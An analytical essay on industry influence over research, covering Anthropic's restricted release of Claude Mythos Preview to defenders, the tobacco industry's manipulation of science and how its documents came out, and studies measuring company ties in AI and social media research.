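On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could help both defenders and attackers find software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had survived for 27 years in a system known for its security. Instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

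*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, saying that both companies had promoted the dangers of a model that hardly anyone could use, though it allowed that the caution might be justified. The cases are similar, but the evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos. Anthropic described flaws that the software's maintainers had confirmed and patched. For many others, it published a digital fingerprint of the details so that people could later check that it had known about them in April. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that the restricted release sounded necessary.

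The comparison with responsible disclosure also fits better than it did in 2019, because the people who received Mythos Preview could fix what it put at risk, which nobody with early access to GPT-2 could do.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A laboratory has a new AI model and can give it to everyone, to nobody, or to defenders first. An attacker has to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. A defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and send it out, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each step has some chance of succeeding in any given week, and a better AI model raises that chance. The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance, so their estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, give these average times for a single flaw:

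| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker ready | Patch sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to everyone speeds up both sides, but the attacker gains more time, and the patch takes just as long to reach users. The patch usually comes first only when defenders alone have the model. In the full calculation, with two flaws, the best policy was to give defenders a 24-week head start, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under a public release to 0.27.

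The ordering is more believable than the 24-week figure. Landolt and colleagues got their weekly chances by asking one language model, GPT-5.1, to play five security experts. When they varied these estimates, a head start remained best in 80 to 95 per cent of trials for each pair of models they compared. But five characters played by the same model may share its mistakes, and the length of the head start depends on a penalty for delay that the researchers chose themselves. Their calculations also leave out rival laboratories, so attackers never get a comparable model from anyone else. They assume a single defender who receives the AI model and can protect everybody, whereas a real laboratory has to decide which defenders to include.

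Anthropic's launch partners were all American. There is a practical case for most of them, since a repair to Windows or Apple's software reaches hundreds of millions of people at once. The case is weaker for JPMorganChase, whose repairs to its own systems do not help other banks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access could give them an advantage over competitors without it. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest investors. These are conflicts of interest. None of this shows that Anthropic chose badly, but outsiders could not see which organisations it had considered and turned down.

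The release also affected organizations that were left out. According to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026), Anthropic and the American government warned major US banks about such models, while British regulators reportedly hurried to assess the danger. A hospital that takes months to install updates may be worse off for a while, because attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that repairs it. Such a hospital needs help installing updates more than it needs access to the model.

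Admitting more organisations also adds risk, since each one has employees who might misuse the model and accounts that somebody might steal. Anthropic accepted some of that risk. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. The company's filters block less at higher levels. Happe and Cito observe that any such scheme raises questions of fairness and policing, because somebody must decide who counts as a legitimate defender.

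Zellers had admitted in 2019 that his team wrote its rules for sharing Grover "in a completely unilateral way", and that another laboratory might choose different ones. He suggested letting reviewers vote on whether to release a model. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing, but in October security teams were still applying to Anthropic.

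## What did the tobacco industry do to research, and how do we know?

The American tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking to protect their sales, whereas Szilard and OpenAI could point to people they hoped to protect by withholding their work. The companies also paid for a great deal of research, much of it sound, and used it to persuade smokers that scientists were still undecided about whether smoking was harmful.

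### The evidence and the "Frank Statement"

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that only two of 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. American researchers published similar results that year. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that cigarette tar had caused skin cancer in mice. Comparisons of patients could not rule out that some other difference between smokers and non-smokers explained the results, but newspaper readers found the mouse experiment hard to dismiss.

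That December the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met to plan a joint response. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would work better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Several of the companies had advertised their own brands as milder or safer. The companies now agreed not to seek an advantage by suggesting that their own cigarettes were less risky, according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a 2010 US Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court.

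On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, reaching about 43 million people, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The text survives in an industry file headed *Jan. 4, 1954*. The companies wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They also announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a respected scientist and advised by a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The advertisement thus appealed to disinterestedness, one of Merton's norms of science.

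Some of the executives may have believed what they signed. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, later said that many officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false. In her 2006 ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the government's case against the companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. So an honest person could have called the question open in January 1954.

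The tobacco companies' own scientists were less doubtful than the companies' public statements that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman of Reynolds called the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming. He also wrote that the company had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or material the company might patent. Until the late 1990s, the companies continued to tell the public that nobody had proved the link.

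### How the research programme worked

Clarence Cook Little, a prominent geneticist, became the committee's scientific director. His associate director, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes a similar research foundation which that industry had set up eleven years earlier. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. The tobacco companies chose the advisory board, and none of its original members was known to think that cigarettes caused disease. In 1964 the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research.

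The Council funded real science, but most of it was largely unrelated to smoking. In 1960, Little testified that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. The "Frank Statement" had promised to investigate whether it did. In a 1989 survey of scientists with Council grants, only one in six said their research concerned the effects of smoking on health. Most of the scientists surveyed believed that smoking caused serious disease.

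The companies still had reasons to pay for this work, because they could cite their spending as evidence that the question was open and name the eminent people who had accepted the money. Philip Morris's research director wrote in 1970 that the industry was interested in evidence "which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease". The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the companies manufactured a controversy by creating financial ties with academics, and that the whole campaign depended on these conflicts of interest.

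Lawyers chose some of the Council's research projects. Its ordinary grants went through its scientific board, but "special projects" and research funded from separate lawyers' accounts did not. The Department of Justice brief says company lawyers directed this research and designed it to give favourable results. The companies then cited the conclusions without disclosing that they had funded the research. The work also helped them find scientists who would testify in court. Kessler wrote that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", in a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

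### Project Whitecoat

From the 1970s, the companies faced evidence that smoke also harmed people nearby. This was a new threat, because they could not say that non-smokers had chosen the risk. In a chapter on this period, the European Environment Agency describes the industry's response as a repeat of its 1950s methods.

In the late 1980s, Philip Morris and its lawyers at Covington & Burling began Project Whitecoat, which recruited scientists abroad to dispute the evidence. They preferred people who had no previous connection with tobacco and had said nothing in public about smoking. SourceWatch's wiki page *Whitecoats* distinguishes these recruits from the consultants who worked for the industry fairly openly. The industry also disguised its role in some organisations. Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco funded it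 and Covington & Burling ran it. All bills went through the law firm to avoid a direct link to the companies.

The companies could benefit from delay even without winning the scientific argument. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy, with help from a congressman, delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years. The agency finished the assessment in December 1992 and classified second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer.

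Hidden ties also affected research on advertising. According to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, the marketing professor J. J. Boddewyn put his name to reports in 1983 and 1986 that argued against advertising bans, without mentioning his work for tobacco companies. In a 1989 journal article, he wrote that he was biased because the industry had paid him as an expert witness.

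### How the documents came out

From outside, the Council looked much like a charity. A critic could have pointed out that few of its grants concerned smoking, but the companies would have answered that they were supporting basic science. The proof that they intended to mislead people comes from their internal papers, which they never meant to publish.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the company's documents and smuggled them out. In 1994 someone anonymously sent about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz at the University of California, San Francisco. The company sued to get them back and lost, and in 1995 the university library put them online. The first research based on the industry's documents appeared that year, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits that research with ending the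 belief that governments could treat tobacco companies as partners.

Court orders produced far more documents. Minnesota and a health insurer sued the companies in 1994 and obtained millions of pages before the case settled in 1998. Later that year the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The agreement required the companies to put their documents on public websites and closed the Council for Tobacco Research and two related organizations. By 2007, litigation had put more than 47 million pages in public archives.

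The federal government's case then tested this material in court. Kessler held a nine-month trial, admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits and set out more than 4,000 findings of fact. She ruled in 2006 that the companies had knowingly deceived the public for over fifty years. They appealed on points of law, and their counsel told the appeals court that they had not challenged any of her findings of fact. The court upheld her ruling on liability in 2009.

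Memos are imperfect evidence of a company's intent, since each shows only what one employee thought. The appeals court doubted that anyone could prove a company's intent by combining what different employees knew, but it upheld the ruling because Kessler could reasonably infer that the senior executives who made the statements knew they were false. The archives are also incomplete, since Kessler found that the companies had destroyed documents, and the missing ones are more likely to have incriminated the companies than to have cleared them.

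### What ties to the industry predicted

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75 (13 per cent).

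After adjusting for differences such as the quality of the reviews and whether they had been peer reviewed, Barnes and Bero estimated an odds ratio of 88.4, with a plausible range from about 16 to 476. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item about the study, wrongly reported this as "88 times more likely", confusing odds with probability. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for those without, a ratio of about 94 before adjustment. Authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm, which is still a very large difference. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, so readers could not have taken it into account.

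Drug research shows a smaller effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. These figures are not directly comparable with those for tobacco, because many drugs do work and independent studies often favour them too, which limits how large the ratio can be.

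The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on the usual checks of method, and they were better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. The bias must therefore come largely from choices that those checks don't cover, such as what to compare the drug with and whether to publish. Companies sometimes control these choices by contract. The University of Bath podcast *Deadly Industry* recounts how a group of Italian researchers withdrew from a trial because the drug company GSK would not discuss the comparison drug or the sample size. The researchers said the company also reserved the right to block publication of their analysis.

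### Choosing scientists instead of corrupting them

Barnes and Bero could not show that money had changed anyone's mind. The tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner explain how selecting scientists in this way could bias a whole field even if every scientist in it stays honest.

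Scientists who study the same question often use different methods, and some methods tend to give results that suit a company. In industrial selection, the company funds scientists who already use those methods. They can then run more studies, publish more papers and train more students, who go on to use the same methods. Other scientists may copy them because they are productive. The field then produces more results that suit the company, even though nobody has changed a result to please it.

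Holman and Bruner's main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1980s doctors gave them to heart attack survivors, hoping to prevent sudden death. Companies paid for studies that measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which they did. In a publicly funded trial that counted deaths instead, patients taking either of two drugs in the class died at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo.

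Holman and Bruner argue that replacing company money with independent grants can make things worse unless other restrictions come with it. Funders usually reward good publication records, and the scientists whom companies have supported will tend to have the best ones.

A company can also influence research by choosing which topics to fund. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco companies could use his work to suggest that something other than cigarettes was to blame.

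### Five studies out of twenty

A company can mislead people without funding any research. Suppose twenty teams each run a small, honest study of a real harm. Fifteen detect the harm, and five miss it by chance. The company then sends doctors only the five studies that missed it.

To see how much damage this selection does, suppose each study has a 75 per cent chance of detecting a real harm and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A study is then 3.8 times as likely to find nothing if the product is safe as if it is harmful (0.95 ÷ 0.25). An undecided doctor who sees five studies that found nothing, and takes them for an ordinary sample, should put the odds that the product is safe at about 800 to 1 (3.8⁵ ≈ 792). A doctor who saw all twenty studies would be practically certain that it was harmful.

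A study is 15 times as likely to detect harm if the harm is real than if it isn't (0.75 ÷ 0.05). If the first doctor also came across two of the fifteen studies that detected harm, the odds would still favour safety by about 3.5 to 1. With three, they would favour harm by about 4 to 1. Knowing that there had been twenty studies would help even more, because about nineteen would have found nothing if the product were safe, and the company could offer only five.

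*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing and simulates it on a computer. In the model, a new treatment is better than an old one, and scientists run tests to find out whether it is and share their results. Policy makers start out sceptical and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that wrongly favour the old treatment. In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99 per cent confident that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was not.

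Small studies are the most useful to the propagandist. In one of the model's standard settings, the old treatment succeeds half the time and the new one 55 per cent of the time. By the model's formula, a study of ten patients has about a 26 per cent chance of making the new treatment look worse. The chance falls to about 13 per cent with 100 patients and to less than 0.1 per cent with 1,000. The same arithmetic applies if the propagandist pays for the research and hides the unwelcome results. A budget for 1,000 patients could fund one large study, which would almost certainly favour the new treatment, or a hundred studies of ten, about 26 of which would favour the old treatment.

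Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists. But adding scientists to the field often left policy makers worse off if they didn't also listen to more of them, because the propagandist then had more outlying results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often more effective than producing one's own, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

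Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. In the model, when a journalist reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if they had seen two results chosen at random. Real reporting on passive smoking was somewhat similar. Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles published between 1981 and 1994, 62 per cent concluded that the research was controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies cited in the articles came from industry-sponsored projects or publications, but more than half of the newspaper articles quoted a tobacco industry representative.

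The simulated policy makers trust everything they receive, regardless of who sent it, which makes them easier to fool than most real officials. Tobacco companies also benefited from advertising, political donations and an addictive product. The model is good evidence that selective sharing can work, but we can't use it to estimate how many years of delay the tactic caused. Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone cannot establish what happened, and they rely on historians for that.

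Peer review does not catch any of this because a reviewer judges one paper at a time. The five studies that found nothing would all pass, and they should. The reviewer cannot know which papers a company will later send to doctors, or which proposals it declined to fund. Someone who reviewed all twenty studies together would find the harm, but only if all twenty had been published, and Barnes and Bero's results show that people who write such reviews may have industry ties themselves. Medical journals now expect researchers to register drug trials in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice, but most other research has no such register.

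### The treaty and the bans

Governments responded first by protecting their own decisions. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires member states to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 describe the industry's interests as irreconcilable with public health and advise governments to meet companies only when necessary, and openly. The documents had given governments good reason for this caution. For example, a 1989 planning paper for a British tobacco company describes the industry's voluntary agreements as a way to head off regulation and gain access to ministers.

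Article 5.3 has not kept the industry out of policymaking. In a 2023 index by campaign groups that scores how well countries follow the article, 43 of 90 countries did worse than in the previous edition. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The article covers only policy, so universities and journals are left to make their own rules.

Many journals have stopped accepting research funded by the tobacco industry. According to the reference work Tobacco in Australia, the American Thoracic Society's journals did so in 1995, *PLOS Medicine* in 2010, and the *BMJ* and several related journals in 2013. Tobacco in Australia also reports a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal that still accepted industry-funded work. Of the papers with authors from the industry, 76 per cent drew conclusions favourable to it and none drew an unfavourable one.

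*How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025) found 44 journals and universities with relevant policies. Of the 23 universities, 18 strictly banned tobacco funding, while others allowed exceptions, for example outside health research. The search looked only for institutions with policies, so these figures do not measure how many have none. Tess Legg, who studies corporate influence on science at the University of Bath, calls the overall response piecemeal.

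A drawback of bans is that they also exclude sound studies, and the companies know more than anyone about their own products. But Legg points out that even rigorous work can serve a sponsor by drawing attention away from its product, as Hueper's did. A journal that judged each paper on its merits would accept such work.

Bans on tobacco funding seem to work fairly well when the industry funds research openly. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The deans of seventeen North American schools of public health publicly refused to take the foundation's grants. In 2024 the foundation changed its name and said it would accept no more tobacco money.

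Hidden funding is harder to stop, because a university cannot refuse tobacco money if it does not know where the money came from. Urai (2026), in *Academic collaborations and public health*, finds that the industry still influences Dutch academia even though attitudes and policies have changed. Leaked documents examined by Sophie Braznell and colleagues at Bath in *"Keep It a Secret"* (2024) suggest that Philip Morris's Japanese affiliate used another company to pay for a Kyoto University study of quitting smoking, leaving no public sign of its involvement.

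## How much company money reaches research on AI and social media?

Most of the evidence about the tobacco industry's funding of research comes from internal documents that lawsuits made public. Researchers studying how much technology companies give to universities have mostly lacked such documents, so they rely on public information, such as awards listed on professors' CVs, sponsors thanked in papers, and company affiliations listed beside authors' names. The share of people or papers they find with company ties ranges from about a tenth to nearly all, depending on which ties they count and where they look, but none of them has calculated the total amount of money.

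### Four computer science departments in 2020

The best-known count is in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, whose title alludes to the tobacco industry's Project Whitecoat. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They read the professors' websites and CVs to see who had ever received a grant or award from any of the fourteen companies in the study. If a published CV mentioned no such award, they assumed there had been none. If a professor had posted too little information to tell, they recorded the answer as unknown. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had written at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

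| Professors | Company funding | None | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The bottom of each range is the share if nobody in the unknown group had company funding, and the top is the share if everybody did. The ranges are wide because the unknown group makes up 44 per cent of all the professors. The true shares are probably below the headline figures, since most academics regard a Google award as an honour and would put it on their website. This is only a guess, because a professor who found such an award embarrassing might post nothing.

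Abdalla and Abdalla were mainly interested in ethics, but their figures don't show that companies gave ethicists special attention. They compared ethicists with other AI professors because companies might simply be interested in AI, whatever its ethics, and the figures suggest that they are. Among professors who had not written about AI ethics, 50 per cent of those with known funding (58 of 116) had received company money. The share was higher among ethicists, but the difference would have disappeared if three of the 19 funded ethicists had turned out to be unfunded.

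The study also found that 97 per cent of the ethicists (32 of 33) had a financial tie to one of the companies. This measure is much broader, because it adds any past job, including internships and consulting, and any company money that helped pay for a doctorate or a postdoctoral post. A summer internship twenty years earlier therefore counts as much as a current grant. On the same measure, 84 per cent of all the professors (125 of 148) and 88 per cent of those in AI (75 of 85) had a tie. The AI figure is a little doubtful, because the published breakdown by university repeats the ethicists' numbers for Stanford and Berkeley and does not add up to the total. The percentages again leave out many professors whose ties were unknown. If all 16 unknown ethicists had no ties, the ethicists' figure would fall from 97 to 65 per cent.

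A tie does not show that anyone's work is biased, and Abdalla and Abdalla said they were not questioning individual researchers' integrity. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google, which would count as a tie on the broader measure, yet he co-wrote one of the sharpest attacks on company funding. To detect bias, someone would have to compare the conclusions of tied and untied researchers, as Barnes and Bero did with reviews of passive smoking. That would be nearly impossible among these ethicists, because only one is known to have no ties on the broader measure.

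The study also found industry ties in publications and events on AI ethics. Of 17 opinion pieces on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, took money from Google in each of its first three years. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS had an organiser who worked for one of the companies or had recently done so. The exception, a workshop on financial services, featured four heads of AI from big banks.

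These findings describe a handful of prestigious institutions in about 2020, and Abdalla and Abdalla warned against applying the funding figures to academics elsewhere. They also counted a small award the same as a large one. In their sample, a few companies mattered most, since Google alone had funded 44 of the 77 professors who had received company money. Abdalla and Abdalla's biggest obstacle was missing information, and they proposed that every researcher post all their funding online.

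### Company funding and company authors

Later studies of AI cover far more research because they count papers, which a computer can search. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Their "Big Tech" category includes any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. Companies funded 10 per cent of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded 51 per cent, and the rest acknowledged no funding. The companies' share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell slightly to 9 per cent in 2022.

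This is a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a sponsor and may not mention free computing time, data or model access. The database also lacked NeurIPS papers, which is a large gap.

The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of papers funded by others. They appear to have calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by the number of papers in the group. This favours the company-funded group because an h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, and there were only 4,801 company-funded papers against 25,190 with other funding. The medians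 are better evidence that other researchers use the companies' work. Companies' papers are cited partly because some of them introduce widely used tools, such as Meta's paper on PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models.

Company-funded papers also tend to cite one another, which the study's title calls "greater insularity". By the study's measure, though, papers with other funding and papers with none favoured their own group even more when citing.

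Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted authors' employers instead. They used a program to sort the authors' affiliations in papers from the main conferences and journals in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36 per cent in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.68 per cent of all the papers had a company affiliation for every author, so in most of the other papers with a company affiliation, company researchers were writing with academics.

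Two conferences, ACL and EMNLP, appear in both studies, with very different results. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in 11 per cent of papers at the two conferences from 2018 to 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 32 per cent of ACL papers and 35 per cent of EMNLP papers since 2000. The different periods may explain some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that a Google employee who writes a paper at work has no Google grant to acknowledge. Bosten and Kleinberg miss the opposite case, a professor who has a Google grant but only a university affiliation. Adding the two figures would count some papers twice, so the combined share is unknown.

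Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest by definition, though they take no position on whether it does harm. Readers can see this conflict because the company's name is on the first page, whereas a past grant or consulting contract may not appear anywhere. They point out that the association behind these conferences did not require authors to declare such interests, although academic journals required the same authors to do so. They suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form.

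### Models, computing power and new PhDs

Companies build most of the notable AI models but write a much smaller share of the papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia. The models were hand-picked for being advanced, much cited or historically significant. In 2024, industry produced 11.5 per cent of AI publications with a known affiliation, and universities produced 68 per cent. In the United States, industry's share was nearly a quarter.

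Industry's share is higher in research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 1,425 such papers to 163 companies, 4,851 to 611 academic institutions, and 239 to other sources. Companies produced about 22 per cent of the papers. Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

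Companies also seem to be publishing less of their most influential work. Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The six evidently leave out papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of that year's top hundred. Still, the fall came while companies were building nearly all the notable models. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that company-funded conference papers have dipped recently because companies are putting out technical reports on their own websites or as preprints instead. A smaller share of the papers is therefore poor evidence that companies have less influence over the field.

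University researchers also depend on companies for computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI's separate dataset of AI chips shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The owners do not necessarily use these chips for research. Epoch AI thinks that most of this computing power probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, and some of the owners rent it to anyone who pays. But a university group that cannot afford the rent may need a company's help, as the two Brown students did when Google provided the computing for their copy of GPT-2. Such help can matter more to a project than a cash award, and a count of acknowledged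 grants can miss it.

The hiring figures are less one-sided. In the United States and Canada, 65 per cent of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024 went to industry, down from 77 per cent in 2022. The number joining companies rose only from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the common story of a brain drain from universities. The figures do weaken that story, but two years of data on new graduates don't show whether senior researchers are leaving.

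### Social media papers in leading journals

None of the AI studies checked whether authors had declared the ties that their journals' rules covered. A group led by Joseph Bak-Coleman of the University of Washington has checked this for research on social media, where scientists often cannot work without a company's cooperation. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues had earlier warned about companies that control the data and fund the people who study it, in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025).

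In the newer study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues collected 295 research articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for any year in which one of the articles' 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written a paper with one of their employees. They found these ties in an open publication database and the companies' award announcements, and checked the jobs and grants by hand against other sources. A tie counted as disclosable if it fell within the period covered by the journal's rules, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

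By this test, 49 per cent of the papers had at least one author with a disclosable tie. Only 20 per cent showed a company tie anywhere in the text, including the affiliations and acknowledgements, and only 13 per cent declared one in the competing-interests statement. So nearly a third of the papers had authors with ties that the paper did not mention. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42 per cent had a disclosable tie.

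The most common tie was a past collaboration, which is also the weakest. A psychologist who once wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft may never have received money from the company and may not have thought to disclose the co-author's employer. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found roughly the same mix of ties in papers that disclosed them and papers that did not. Collaborations should have made up a much larger share of the undisclosed ties if authors had only been overlooking them.

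A paper counts as having a company tie if any one of its authors has one, so half of the papers could have ties even though only 21 per cent of authors did. If ties were distributed randomly at that rate, 51 per cent of papers with three authors would include an author with one (1 − 0.79³). In fact, a small group had most of the ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author received funding from each company or collaborated with it, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had a tie. It is unclear whether companies seek out prominent scientists or help to make them prominent.

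Papers with company ties also received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news stories and policy documents. This too has several possible explanations, including that these papers may use data that only companies can provide.

### Editors, reviewers and the 80 per cent estimate

Some of these journals use working academics as editors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 of these editors, who had handled 167 of the papers. An editor with a recent tie had handled 35 per cent of those papers, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. About 11 per cent of the papers handled by editors with ties, or roughly six, were by the editor's own recent co-authors. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

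They report that editors were nearly twice as likely as authors to have a tie (34 per cent against 21). However, they searched only public data for authors' ties, while for editors they also read CVs. Public data revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The study has therefore probably missed many of the authors' grants, and the real difference between editors and authors may be smaller.

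The most quoted result is that only about one paper in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This figure is partly extrapolated, because most reviewers are anonymous. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could identify 82 reviewers, on 49 papers, and about 30 per cent of them had recent ties. They found a tied author or editor for 194 of the 295 papers. For the other 101, they assumed two reviewers each, with the same chance of a tie as the named ones. The chance that at least one of the two has a tie is then 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. That would add about 50 papers, bringing the share with ties to roughly 83 per cent. Their statistical model gives 79.9 per cent, with a plausible range from 74 to 85.

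Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical. But if anonymous reviewers had ties only half as often as the named ones, the same rough calculation would still give about 75 per cent, because two thirds of the papers qualify without counting reviewers. The estimate's definition of a tie is more open to criticism. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the remaining fifth of papers as independent of "industry influence", but a paper does not count as independent if one of its reviewers wrote an article with a Google employee three years earlier. Such a reviewer could favour the company, but the study does not show that any did.

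### What the tied papers were about

The variation in company ties between topics is the closest the study comes to evidence of influence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups by their shared references. Company ties were unusually common in the group on how misinformation spreads, which included many experiments on why people share false headlines, and unusually rare in the group on how platforms themselves behave. Papers on mental health, political behaviour and social networks had ties about as often as the full collection.

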